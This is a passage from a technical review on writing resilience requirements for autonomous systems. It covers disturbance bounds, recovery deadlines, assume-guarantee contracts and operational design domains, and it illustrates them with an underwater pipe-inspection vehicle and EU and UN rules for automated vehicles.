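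The working group's example was a robot that looks after patients in a hospital's emergency waiting room, with quality measured in patients served per hour. The group discussed adding up a weighted mix of settling time and percentage over all disturbances. A single total makes it easy to compare two robots, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the total, like an average, can hide one terrible recovery. Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping the pairs separate, although their comparison sometimes has no winner.

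Measures based on a performance curve also depend on where a dip is taken to begin and end. Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025), in *RESMETRIC*, present a tool that builds on the seminar's discussions and computes many such measures. They tried it on four programs that classify gases in pipes while the sensors slowly degrade. One program never learned after its initial training, got worse over time and stayed below the 80% accuracy threshold throughout. When the tool looked for dips between local peaks, this program received the highest score for antifragility, meaning improvement in resilience over time, and a program that kept learning received the lowest. With another way of finding dips, the tool found only one dip for the learning program and could not compute its score. The recovery formula has less of this problem, because the property $\varphi$ determines exactly when a violation starts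 and stops.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula captures the timing of a violation precisely, but it captures nothing else about it. In the first trace, $y$ was 5 at steps 0 to 2, one unit above the permitted range. If $y$ had been 500 at those steps, the pair would still have been $(1,2)$.

Koenig and colleagues' tool reports depth separately, as the lowest performance during a dip, along with the level that performance returns to, which may be lower than before. The area measure combines depth and length, but they warn that a deep, short dip can have the same area as a shallow, long one. Suppose performance falls by 80% for one minute in one system and by 8% for ten minutes in another. The areas are equal, but if the property is "at least 95% of normal performance" and the deadline is five minutes, the first system passes and the second fails. That result might be right for a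 website, but it would be badly wrong for an aircraft losing lift.

The simplest remedy is a second requirement that limits depth at all times. For example, the vehicle might have to return to within 1 metre of its line in four seconds and never stray more than 5 metres from it.

A recovery formula also does not account for harm done before recovery. A drone that hits a wall and bounces off may regain its 1.5-metre clearance well within 4 seconds. The formula is therefore acceptable for the clearance only if that distance is a safety margin and a separate rule forbids the drone from ever touching the building. Burton and colleagues describe a similar division in the seminar's discussion of safety, where a resilient system may let its usefulness fall, even to zero, as long as its risk stays within a fixed limit. In these terms, a recovery requirement can apply to usefulness but not to the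 limit on risk, which must hold throughout.

Some harm remains after the property holds again. When the vehicle sees the pipe again, it still hasn't inspected the stretch it passed while it couldn't see the pipe. If every metre matters, the requirement must also specify that the vehicle goes back over the missed stretch, or at least reports where it is.

Recovery can also use up resources that the system needs later. *Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) measures the extra energy a system needs to meet its specification under undesired effects, compared with normal operation. Two vehicles may both find the pipe in three seconds, one by diving gently and the other by running every thruster at full power. After fifty silt clouds, only the first may have enough charge to get home.

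Finally, the pair does not account for the size of the disturbance. A vehicle that recovers from a thin haze in three seconds scores the same as one that recovers from a dense cloud in three seconds, provided both then keep the pipe in view for the same length of time. Saoud and colleagues do measure size, as the largest disturbance the system can tolerate.

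## How can a requirement say how large a disturbance must be tolerated?

To compute the largest disturbance that a system can tolerate, Saoud and colleagues describe the system by an equation that gives its next state from its present one, plus a disturbance $w$ at each step. For a requirement $\psi$ and a starting state $x_0$, the resilience is

$$g_\psi(x_0)=\sup\{\varepsilon\ge 0 \;:\; \text{every trajectory from } x_0 \text{ with } |w|\le\varepsilon \text{ at each step satisfies } \psi\}$$

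Here "sup" means the upper limit of the values of $\varepsilon$ that qualify. The disturbance may take any value up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction at every step, so a single bad sequence disqualifies a value of $\varepsilon$.

Resilience is zero both for a system that breaks the requirement without any disturbance and for one that meets it with no room to spare. Saoud and colleagues therefore mention a signed version, in which a negative number shows how large a disturbance could get without making a failing system meet the requirement.

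### A vehicle that halves its error every second

Suppose the underwater vehicle follows a straight line above the pipe, and $x$ is its sideways distance from that line in metres. Every second the steering removes half of the offset, and the water pushes the vehicle sideways by $w$ metres:

$$x_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le \varepsilon$$

In this illustrative case, the vehicle starts on the line and must stay within 1 metre of it. The offset is largest when the water pushes at full strength, moving the vehicle $\varepsilon$ metres, in the same direction every second. The effect of each push halves every later second, so after three seconds the offset is $\varepsilon + \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/4 = 1.75\varepsilon$. This is within 1 metre only if $\varepsilon$ is at most 4/7.

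| Time the requirement covers | Largest possible offset | Largest push tolerated each second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $\varepsilon$ | 1 m |
| 2 seconds | $1.5\varepsilon$ | 0.667 m |
| 3 seconds | $1.75\varepsilon$ | 0.571 m |
| No limit | approaches $2\varepsilon$ | 0.5 m |

A supplier could correctly quote 0.571 metres for a three-second test, but that figure would be wrong for a six-hour dive, because a push of that size leaves the vehicle 1.07 metres off its line after the fourth second. The figure also depends on where the vehicle starts. From half a metre off the line, the three-second figure falls to 0.536 metres.

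The example also quantifies the earlier objection to robustness values. In still water the vehicle stays on its line, so its recording satisfies the requirement by one metre. A second vehicle whose steering removes only a tenth of the offset each second produces the same recording and so the same robustness value. But the pushes on it add up to $10\varepsilon$, so it tolerates only 0.1 metres a second, a fifth of what the first vehicle tolerates.

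One might expect a recovery deadline to raise the figure. Let the vehicle stray beyond 1 metre as long as it returns within two seconds. Under a steady push of 0.51 metres, the offset settles at 1.02 metres and never comes back, so the tolerated push is still 0.5. The deadline helps only if the disturbance is brief. If the water pushes for a single second and then stops, the vehicle can be thrown 4 metres off its line and still return in time, because two halvings bring 4 metres down to 1. A requirement that sets a size should therefore also set a duration, for example:

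> The vehicle shall stay within 1 metre of its planned line throughout a six-hour dive, while currents and all other influences together push it sideways by up to 0.5 metres in any second.

### Exact and conservative bounds

The vehicle's equation is linear, so the effects of separate pushes add up. For linear systems, Saoud and colleagues compute the bound exactly when the system must stay in a region with flat sides, or be inside one at a set time. The calculation reduces to the one in the table. For each side of the region and each time step, the room the undisturbed system has is divided by the total weight of all the pushes so far, and the smallest result is the bound. Their proof uses Farkas' lemma, which replaces a condition on infinitely many disturbances with a finite list of linear inequalities.

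Saoud and colleagues' printed formula for staying in a region has $\varepsilon$ where their proof has $1/\varepsilon$. Taken literally, the printed formula would imply that most systems can tolerate a disturbance of any size. The later paper on controllers, discussed below, gives the formula to use when programming this.

An exact answer for one starting point is of limited use if the vehicle could start anywhere in an area. For linear systems and requirements of this kind, checking the corners of the area is enough. In one example from Saoud and colleagues, the system may start anywhere in a square and must be inside a given box after three steps. Starting from the four corners, it tolerates disturbances of up to 0.417, 0.138, 0.120 and 0.117, so it tolerates disturbances of up to 0.117 from anywhere in the square.

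Most real vehicles are nonlinear; drag, for instance, grows faster than speed. Saoud and colleagues offer two methods for such systems and test both on a car following another car, where the gap must be between 60.2 and 60.5 metres after four steps. The first method encloses the true equations between two linear ones and gives a bound of 0.0042. The second picks a disturbance size $\varepsilon$, uses a solver to search for a disturbance of that size that breaks the requirement, and narrows the range by repeated halving. It gives a bound of 0.0121, nearly three times as large. A buyer comparing two suppliers' figures therefore needs to know whether both used the same method.

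That single figure of 0.0121 allows the lead car's speed to be off by 0.012 metres per second, which is tiny for cars travelling at around 15 metres per second. It also allows a force in the model to be off by 16.6 newtons, about a third of its assumed value. The tolerances are so unequal because one $\varepsilon$ limits every equation, whatever its units. The method for linear systems accepts disturbance sets of other shapes, so an engineer can first scale each disturbance by the size expected in service.

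*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed time steps and uses STL. It draws an envelope around the undisturbed trajectory, wide enough to contain every trajectory that disturbances up to $\varepsilon$ could produce, and finds the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the requirement still holds inside it. This value is a lower bound on the disturbance the system can tolerate, and a loose envelope can make it too low to be useful. For an electric motor that had to stay within set limits for 20 seconds, the paper's envelope gave a bound of 0.2089. A cruder envelope gave 0.0000000002, and an engineer relying on that bound would have rejected a good motor.

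Das and colleagues illustrate such a bound with a traffic example. An autonomous car crosses the path of a fire truck at an intersection and must stay at least 3 metres away from it. They guarantee this distance for disturbances that change the car's velocity by up to 2.09 metres per second. In their simulation, a disturbance of 3 metres per second caused a collision. The true limit is somewhere between the two, so if a requirement asked for 2.5 metres per second, neither the supplier nor the buyer could prove whether the car met it. For nonlinear systems, they subtract the error of the linear approximation from the bound, and the result holds only near the operating point used for the approximation.

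### Combining requirements

A vehicle usually has to meet several requirements at once. For "$\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$", the tolerated disturbance is the smaller of the two separate figures:

$$g_{\psi_1\wedge\psi_2} = \min(g_{\psi_1}, g_{\psi_2})$$

If the vehicle can hold its line against pushes of up to 0.5 metres and its depth against pushes of up to 0.3 metres (illustrative figures), it can do both against pushes of up to 0.3 metres. Adding a clause to a contract can therefore lower the largest push the vehicle can tolerate, but never raise it. When that figure is too low, the engineer can find the clause responsible by computing the figure for each clause separately.

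For "$\psi_1$ or $\psi_2$", the larger of the two figures is only a minimum:

$$g_{\psi_1\vee\psi_2} \ge \max(g_{\psi_1}, g_{\psi_2})$$

In an example from Saoud and colleagues, two boxes share an edge, and the undisturbed system lands exactly on that edge. Even the smallest disturbance can push it out of either box, so the requirement to land in a particular box has a resilience of zero. But a system pushed out of one box lands in the other, and the requirement to land in at least one of the boxes tolerates a disturbance of 0.5.

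This matters for deadlines, because "within five seconds" is a series of conditions joined by "or": the pipe is in view after one second, or after two, and so on. An engineer who computes a figure for each second separately and takes the best one gets a safe figure, but it may be far too low. A vehicle might always find the pipe in time, but after two seconds in one current and four in another, so that no single second works for every current.

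### Controllers that raise the bound

So far the steering has been fixed. If it removed the whole offset every second instead of half, the next offset would equal the latest push, and the vehicle would tolerate pushes of up to 1 metre instead of 0.5. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the controller and the disturbance bound together. The engineer picks a form for the controller, such as a linear rule that maps position to command, and the optimiser searches for the settings that let it tolerate the largest disturbance.

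For linear systems with linear controllers, Ait Si and colleagues turn this into an ordinary optimisation problem without sampling any disturbances. That version puts no limits on the commands. Limits matter in the steering example because removing the whole offset in one second takes stronger thrusters than removing half. When they include such limits, or nonlinear systems, they test a finite sample of disturbances, so the guarantee is probabilistic rather than certain.

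In the paper's main example, a mobile robot must pass through one region at step 2, stay in another from step 4 to step 6, and remain inside a larger area throughout. The best linear rule in the paper tolerates a disturbance of 0.0686 at each step. This rule is "maximally resilient" only within one family of controllers. It gives the same command whenever the robot is in the same place, regardless of the time. A controller that also used the time could aim for the middle of the right region at each step, so only the latest disturbance would push the robot off target. The narrowest region is 0.55 units across, so that controller would tolerate 0.275, four times as much. A low figure for the best controller may therefore reflect the family of controllers more than the robot, and an engineer should try another family before relaxing the requirement.

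### Contracts between subsystems

Large systems combine parts from several suppliers, and each part disturbs the others. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) uses the disturbance each part can tolerate to work out what the other parts must guarantee. An *assume-guarantee contract* pairs an assumption about a part's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. The algorithm treats the influence of neighbouring parts as a disturbance, computes how much of it each part can tolerate, and turns that amount into a new requirement on the neighbours. It repeats these steps until the requirements stop changing.

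Suppose the vehicle tows a sonar sled, whose pull moves the vehicle sideways each second by a tenth of the sled's offset from the line. The vehicle tolerates a push of up to 0.5 metres each second, so the sled must stay within 5 metres of the line. If the sled's supplier had planned for 8 metres, the contract reduces that to 5. The algorithm then checks the vehicle's effect on the sled. If the sled also halves its offset every second, it can stay within 5 metres despite pushes of up to 2.5 metres each second. The vehicle is never more than a metre off the line and pushes the sled by at most 0.2 metres each second. Neither requirement needs to change again, so the two suppliers can work separately.

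For a system with two parts, Monir and colleagues prove that these assumptions are the loosest possible, provided the algorithm finishes and each assumption sets a single size limit that is the same in all directions. With three or more parts, the engineer has to divide each part's tolerance among its neighbours, and a poor division can make the contracts stricter than necessary. They tried the method on a simulated power network with five units, in which every voltage had to come within 45 volts of 450. The influence a unit could tolerate from its neighbours ranged from 24.73 for one load to 75.66 for another, so the first load's neighbours must influence it less.

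Working separately causes some waste, because each supplier prepares for a neighbour that pushes as hard as the contract permits at the worst possible moments. The real sled follows known rules and may never do that.

### Counting disturbances in random environments

Some disturbances are easier to count than to measure, such as a gust that pushes a drone to the right instead of up, or a thruster that fails to execute one command. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) studies a system whose actions have random outcomes with known probabilities, and assumes that an adversary can sometimes override the chosen action. A strategy's *breaking point* is the smallest number of overrides that makes its chance of success unacceptably low.

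In the opening example, a drone can fly to its target close to some trees or take a route with more clearance. Both routes succeed if nothing interferes, but a single gust can drive the drone on the first route into a tree. Modeling wind as a small random error would hide this risk, because the average hardly changes. Assuming that the wind is always as bad as possible would rule out efficient routes unnecessarily.

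Grover and colleagues count overrides in two ways. The worst-case breaking point is the number the adversary must have available in a single run, and the expected breaking point is the average number it uses per run. In one small example, the strategy must reach its goal with a probability above 0.4. One override per run can't prevent that but two can, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. But the adversary can break the strategy with an average of only 1.1 overrides if it always interferes in the first state and interferes one time in five in the second. For a single valuable vehicle, the worst-case figure seems better because an average can hide a rare situation in which very few overrides are enough.

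Sometimes no finite number of overrides can stop the vehicle from reaching its goal. A current that pushes it back a few times only delays its arrival at a docking station, so the current must keep pushing to prevent it from arriving. In such cases, Grover and colleagues measure the share of all steps at which overrides must occur. A requirement based on a count might be that the vehicle shall reach its dock with 95% probability even if any three of its manoeuvres go wrong (illustrative figures). Such a requirement needs no estimate of how likely a manoeuvre is to go wrong.

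The count treats all overrides alike, so a gentle nudge and a violent one each use up one of the three. Grover and colleagues suggest adding weights as a later extension. They call these disturbances unmodelled because the model gives them no probability. But the model does list what each override can do, so it doesn't cover a drifting net unless the net is on that list.

### The effort that tolerance demands

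The extra energy that *Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications* measures is the difference between two values:

$$r = E_{\text{disturbed}} - E_{\text{undisturbed}}$$

Each $E$ is the least control effort that meets the requirement, measured as the sum of the squared commands. The first $E$ assumes the worst disturbance within a set limit. Higher values of $E$ are worse, unlike those of the other figures in this section.

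On a model of a fighter jet, the same disturbance limit required very different amounts of extra control effort for two tasks. Keeping the jet's rotation rates within bounds for six steps took 1.787 extra, about 37 times the 0.048 needed to bring them within the same bounds at the fifth step. The first task requires the controller to correct every deviation, while the second lets it ignore deviations along the way. An engineer who requires the bounds to hold throughout, when meeting them by the end would be enough, may therefore waste battery charge.

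The figures are in squared commands, not joules, so somebody has to convert them before comparing them with a battery's capacity. The calculation also looks for one fixed sequence of commands that works against every allowed disturbance, and a controller that measured and responded to each push might need less energy. With a realistic controller and a model of the battery, a requirement could set both the disturbance to be tolerated and the extra energy allowed. For example, it could state that the vehicle shall hold its line against pushes of 0.5 metres a second while using at most 30% more energy than in still water (illustrative figures).

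### Software without a number to push

Some disturbances, such as a lost message, cannot be measured as a distance. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) describes the tolerated disturbances as a set instead of a number. An engineer models the environment as states with transitions between them, and a *deviation* adds transitions that the original model did not allow. A program's robustness is the largest set of deviations under which it still satisfies its required property.

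For illustration, suppose a ship sends "start" and "stop" messages to the vehicle through the water, and in the model each message arrives exactly once. One deviation lets messages arrive twice, and another lets them disappear. The required property is that the vehicle never surfaces under the ship. One program might preserve this property when messages are duplicated but not when they are lost, while a second might preserve it only when they are lost. Unlike two numbers, these two sets of tolerated deviations can't be ranked, because neither contains the other, so neither program is more robust. The buyer has to decide which deviations matter and name them in the requirement.

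The number of possible sets also grows quickly with the size of the model. A model with three states and two actions has 18 possible transitions, which form 262,144 sets. Many of these sets allow physically impossible events, such as a message arriving before the ship has sent it. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) uses a similar definition and adds a constraint, based on knowledge of the system, that excludes physically impossible deviations.

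Under specifications like the mine pump's, one broken assumption could free a controller from its requirements for the rest of the year. Roderick Bloem and colleagues instead require the system's failures to stay in proportion to violations of its assumptions. If the vehicle's designers assume that silt clouds come at least 35 seconds apart, the requirement might permit at most two late recoveries for each cloud that comes too soon (illustrative figures).

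The steering example already behaves in this way, because the offset never exceeds twice the size of the push. A current of 0.6 metres a second, which is above the limit, takes the vehicle at most 1.2 metres off its line. A limit alone does not guarantee this, since another vehicle with the same limit of 0.5 might spin out of control at 0.51. It seems sensible to require both a disturbance size up to which the vehicle must meet the requirement in full and a maximum rate at which its performance may worsen beyond that size.

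Proportion also has a weakness, because someone must decide what counts as one violation. Ten clouds in a minute might count as ten violations, or as one if they are treated as a single storm.

### Contracts with uncertain states

Madni, Erwin and Sievers (2020), in *Constructing Models for Systems Resilience*, object to equating resilience with withstanding a disturbance. They call that robustness, and reserve "resilience" for systems that adapt, often by reorganising themselves. They also consider contracts with fixed assumptions and guarantees poorly suited to unexpected disruptions, because they can't change when the system meets something new.

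Their alternative, the *resilience contract*, replaces the assumption with a belief and the guarantee with a reward. The system can't observe its true state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. The model includes hidden states for conditions that the designers did not describe. These states start with a low probability, and the system can add more when an observation fits no existing state.

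In a hypothetical example, a drone photographs a target. It returns to base if its battery voltage falls below one threshold, and lands if the voltage falls below a second, lower threshold. Each rule refers to the most probable state, so the drone continues to the target if it is probably healthy, probably has enough charge and has probably not arrived. Hidden states represent readings that match none of the expected battery conditions, and one of these states makes the health model output "unknown".

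Unlike the Bayesian updating described earlier, this could let a vehicle with a net around its frame detect an unfamiliar problem, but only if the readings didn't resemble those of weak thrusters. Somebody must also have decided beforehand what the vehicle should do in a state it can't identify.

For a buyer, the larger difference is what the contract guarantees. Saoud and colleagues' bound covers every disturbance up to a given size. Under a rule based on the most probable state, the drone can fly on when its battery has a 51% chance of being full and a 49% chance of being nearly empty. Learning also changes the model after the supplier has verified it. The two kinds of contract could be combined, with a fixed bound for the behaviour that must never fail and a learning model to choose among actions that satisfy that bound.

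### Does the bound cover disturbances that nobody modelled?

The example requirement for the vehicle can cover currents "and all other influences together" because the bound can be stated without naming a cause. Anything that shifts the vehicle sideways counts towards the same 0.5 metres a second, including errors in the model itself.

Suppose the real steering removes only 40% of the offset each second instead of half. The next offset is then $0.6x$ plus the push from the water, which equals $0.5x$ plus an extra $0.1x$ plus the push. While the vehicle is within a metre of its line, the extra term is at most 0.1 metres, so this steering error uses up 0.1 of the budget and leaves 0.4 for the current. If a drifting net also drags the vehicle steadily to one side by 0.2 metres a second, 0.2 remains. The calculation holds even though nobody who wrote the requirement had thought of nets. In this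 respect the bound covers unmodelled disturbances, and more precisely than a general instruction to handle unexpected events.

The budget covers only effects that enter the equation where $w$ does and stay within the limit. If a fault makes the position sensor always read 0.4 metres, the steering removes half of that reading and so moves the vehicle 0.2 metres in the same direction every second. While the vehicle is near its line, this is equivalent to a push of about 0.2, well within the budget. But the steering no longer corrects the vehicle's actual offset, so by the time the vehicle is a metre away, the fault has the effect of a push of 0.7. Even in still water, a vehicle that starts on its line is outside the limit after six seconds.

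Other disturbances do not appear in the equation. If the pipe has shifted 3 metres since the last survey, the vehicle can follow its planned line perfectly and inspect bare seabed. A silt cloud hides the pipe without pushing the vehicle off that line. In both cases the vehicle meets the requirement as written, because $x$ is the distance to the planned line, but the operator does not get the view of the pipe they wanted.

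Oceanographers' estimates of currents can justify asking for 0.5 metres, but nobody can estimate the size of a disturbance whose cause is unidentified, so the engineer must add a margin by judgement. The vehicle can help by comparing each measured offset with the one its model predicted, since the difference shows how much of the budget was used in that second. A requirement could oblige the vehicle to report any difference above 0.4 metres (an illustrative threshold), whatever the cause. This check would catch a strong current or a heavy net, but it would miss the stuck sensor. If the sensor is stuck at 0.4 metres, the model predicts 0.2 each time, so the difference stays at 0.2, below the threshold, while the vehicle leaves its line.

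## What can be required when a disturbance lies outside every model?

A disturbance bound leaves out some surprises, such as a stuck sensor or a pipe that has shifted since the last survey. An engineer can still write requirements for such cases by describing the response and leaving the disturbance out. For the underwater vehicle, five requirements of this type might read as follows (all figures are illustrative):

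- **Detection:** The vehicle shall detect within ten seconds that it has left its design conditions.
- **Fallback:** It shall then surface clear of the ship and wait.
- **Human performance:** It shall keep the pipe in view whenever a competent pilot watching the same video could do so.
- **Process:** The supplier shall investigate every unexplained loss of the pipe within 30 days and correct the cause in all its vehicles.
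- **Improvement:** After each such loss, the vehicle shall recover faster when the same thing happens again.

Most experience with such wording comes from road vehicles, because regulators must decide whether to allow them on streets that nobody can fully describe.

### Detecting that the conditions no longer hold

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The driving system must recognise the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), detect when an ODD condition is no longer met, and anticipate when the vehicle will leave the ODD. When it reaches a limit, it must stop the vehicle safely and warn the operator, if there is one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules from 24 March 2026, left these requirements unchanged and added others for cars that park themselves.

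Anticipation matters because a car needs room to stop. Under the regulation, it should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. For example, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would take about seven seconds and 96 metres to stop at that rate. If it detected a fog bank only 40 metres ahead, it would travel about 56 metres into the fog before stopping.

Any detection rule assumes that leaving the ODD changes something the system measures. The manufacturer sets the ODD, and the regulation lists conditions that the system must recognise, including rain, fog, light, road markings and road type. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns such a list into parameters that software can check. In its example, a lane must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the tool rejects any other value. The definition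 is *restrictive*, meaning that the ODD contains only what the engineer has listed, whereas a *permissive* definition contains everything the engineer has not excluded.

In principle, a restrictive ODD handles unforeseen disturbances better than a permissive one. Nobody thought to list drifting nets, so a vehicle caught in one is outside a restrictive ODD but inside a permissive one. But the vehicle can check only the parameters it has. If visibility is 12 metres and the current is 0.3 metres per second (illustrative readings), both within range, the vehicle continues operating with the net around its frame.

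One way round this is for the vehicle to check its own performance as well as its surroundings. The EU rules require a driving system to evaluate its ability to perform the entire driving task. The underwater vehicle could treat losing track of the pipe for more than 15 seconds as an exit from its ODD, whatever the cause. This would catch many surprises that nobody had listed, but it would miss those where the vehicle makes an error while its confidence stays high, for example when it follows an abandoned cable that looks like the pipe.

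More sensitive detection also causes more false alarms, and a vehicle that surfaces at every unusual reading will inspect little pipe. Under the EU's parking rules, a car that seems to have left its ODD because of a temporary positioning error may continue its trip once the system has confirmed that it is still inside. The rules set no time limit for that confirmation. This probably matters little in a car park, where the top speed is 30 kilometres an hour, but a requirement for a motorway would need a limit.

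### Where a vehicle may stop

The EU regulation defines a *minimal risk condition* as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle can respond this way whatever the cause, so the condition is useful against unmodelled disturbances. But an aeroplane in flight has no equivalent state, and even for a road vehicle the rule assumes that stopping is safer than continuing and that the vehicle can still stop.

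The definition also doesn't specify how far the risk must fall. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, shows how the wording has loosened. In January 2020, the condition was a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, its purpose was to "reduce the risk of a crash". A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be less likely to crash than one that drives on blind, so it could meet the June definition, though it is hard to argue that its risk is minimal.

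The UN's newer rules use a weaker term, *mitigated risk condition*. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. They consist of UN Regulation 185, which covers vehicle approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which countries are to incorporate into their own law. Neither takes effect everywhere immediately. Under the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, Regulation 185 counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. A country that cannot incorporate the global regulation must give notice of the reason, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

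The UN requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Draft guidance, summarised in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, calls for a full stop with the parking brake on. Its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. These options differ greatly in risk, especially at night.

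In April, while the rules were still in draft, SAE, the engineering society behind the widely used levels of driving automation, proposed new wording for the reporting duties. According to the rationale in SAE's *ADS* (2026), the draft would require manufacturers to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe location, which it left undefined, or conflicts that occurred along the way. Hypothetically, a manufacturer could report a year without failures even if its cars had repeatedly stopped on level crossings. Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco have shown that poor stopping places are a practical problem. In September, a UK paper still listed the definition of the condition, its risk assessment and the duties that follow it as open questions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

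It seems better to define a safe stop by its effect on others than by a list of unsafe places, because such a list is also a model and will leave something out, such as the ramp of a car ferry. Suppose drivers behind the car are travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, take 1.5 seconds to react and brake at 6 metres per second squared (illustrative values). They need about 106 metres to stop. A requirement for such a road could therefore be that the stopped car is visible from at least 110 metres behind and leaves room for a fire engine to pass.

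### How good a fallback must the vehicle have?

The phrase "minimal risk" also leaves unclear which limitations count. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published two readings of it. The *attainable* condition is the best the vehicle can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition is the one it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, even if its driving system cannot achieve it.

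Suppose a car's only forward camera fails 200 metres before a wide shoulder. The attainable condition is a stop in the lane, because the car cannot see the shoulder. The expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because the shoulder is there and the brakes and steering work. If the requirement is based on the attainable condition, a manufacturer that fits a worse backup faces an easier requirement, which is the same problem as a system lowering its own target. Basing the requirement on the expected condition avoids this problem and in effect obliges the manufacturer to fit a second camera.

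The EU text seems closer to the expected reading. It specifies a stop in "the safest possible place", given the traffic and infrastructure, and allows for damaged brakes or steering. But it permits harder braking after a severe failure of the driving system.

A fallback may also depend on the conditions that the vehicle has just left. In the main example of *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), an automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD, and a remote operator drives it through over the mobile network. If the connection fails halfway, the operator loses control, and the car's own system may be unable to stop it properly because it was not designed for construction sites.

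Braking in a straight line is not a reliable response, since several of the same researchers found in earlier simulations of an urban road that it could be unsafe when another vehicle was following. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that the ODD should extend only as far as the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, using a system built solely for that purpose. They also distinguish a minimal risk condition from a *safe state*, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A vehicle in a minimal risk condition may still pose an unreasonable risk.

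This suggests testing any fallback requirement by checking whether the fallback needs less than the normal service does. For example, the underwater vehicle could carry a ballast weight held by an electromagnet, which would release the weight if the power failed. The vehicle would then float up without a working camera, thruster or computer. This would work for a wide range of unforeseen disturbances, but not if the vehicle were caught in a net snagged on the pipe.

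Restarting is also hard to specify. Under the EU rules, the car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. If nobody modelled the cause, the self-checks are not designed to detect it, so they may find no fault and let the car drive back into the same trouble. An engineer could require a vehicle that cannot identify the cause to stay put until a person has examined it. That is safer for one vehicle, but if the same disturbance stops a hundred cars at once, they may block streets across a city until somebody reaches them.

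### As good as a competent human

A vehicle could be required to cope as well as a person would, instead of stopping. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) quotes the main clause of the UN regulation, which requires the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This requirement doesn't need a list of disturbances, because one can ask what such a driver would have done in any situation, however strange.

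That assumes people would agree on the answer. The Department regards this driver as better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. In an earlier UK consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it, and many asked what it meant. Members of the public in government workshops also found it somewhat ambiguous. They tended to explain it in terms of behaviour, such as good control of the car, and seldom mentioned accident statistics.

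Manufacturers will have considerable freedom in interpreting the standard. According to draft guidance summarised in another of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* entries, the standard is a general comparator, and each manufacturer should explain how it applies the concept. A manufacturer may use a reference driver, a set of competent behaviours or a mixture, and no approach is presumed better. The guidance may come to a vote in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

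Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argued in its comments on the draft that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. This is a fair objection, but objective criteria have a drawback here. Suppose a manufacturer represents the competent driver with a formula in which the driver brakes 0.75 seconds after another car cuts in (an illustrative figure). An assessor can test for that, but the formula does not specify a response when a mattress falls off a lorry or a crowd runs into the road, which are the cases the human standard was supposed to cover.

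Counting crashes is another way to make the comparison objective. The Department cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that its driverless cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, but a fleet can have few crashes in total and still handle surprises poorly. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them in a situation nobody foresaw. Over the same distance, an automated fleet has 15 in ordinary situations and ten in unforeseen ones. The fleet has 75% fewer crashes overall but ten times as many in unforeseen situations.

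*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) raises two other difficulties with "safer than a human driver". A like-for-like human baseline is complicated to construct, and total risk may fall while risk shifts from some people to others. For example, a fleet that halves passenger deaths but kills more cyclists could still reduce total deaths.

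### Setting the limits of machine vision by human sight

Researchers have directly measured human performance in one part of driving, recognising what is in an image. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) starts from the rule that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the software's either.

To turn this rule into a number, they distort images in a controlled way, for example by blurring them, and score how much each image has visibly changed. They then ask people to identify what the images show. The software must cope with every distortion up to the largest visible change at which people still do as well as on the original images. The experiments covered eight types of distortion and about 2,000 participants.

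Hu and colleagues define two versions of the requirement. *Correctness-preservation* means the software is right as often on the distorted images as on the originals. *Prediction-preservation* means it gives the same answer before and after the distortion, whether or not the answer is right. A tester can check prediction-preservation on unlabelled images, but a system that always mistakes a certain shadow for a pipe would pass. Hu and colleagues checked 13 trained image classifiers and found reliability gaps that existing methods had missed.

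For the underwater vehicle, an engineer could show experienced pilots clear and degraded footage of the pipe. If the pilots find the pipe equally well until the change in the image reaches, for example, 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the vehicle must also find it up to 0.6. This applies whether the blur comes from silt, a scratched lens or something nobody has thought of, as long as its effect on the image resembles a distortion in the experiment.

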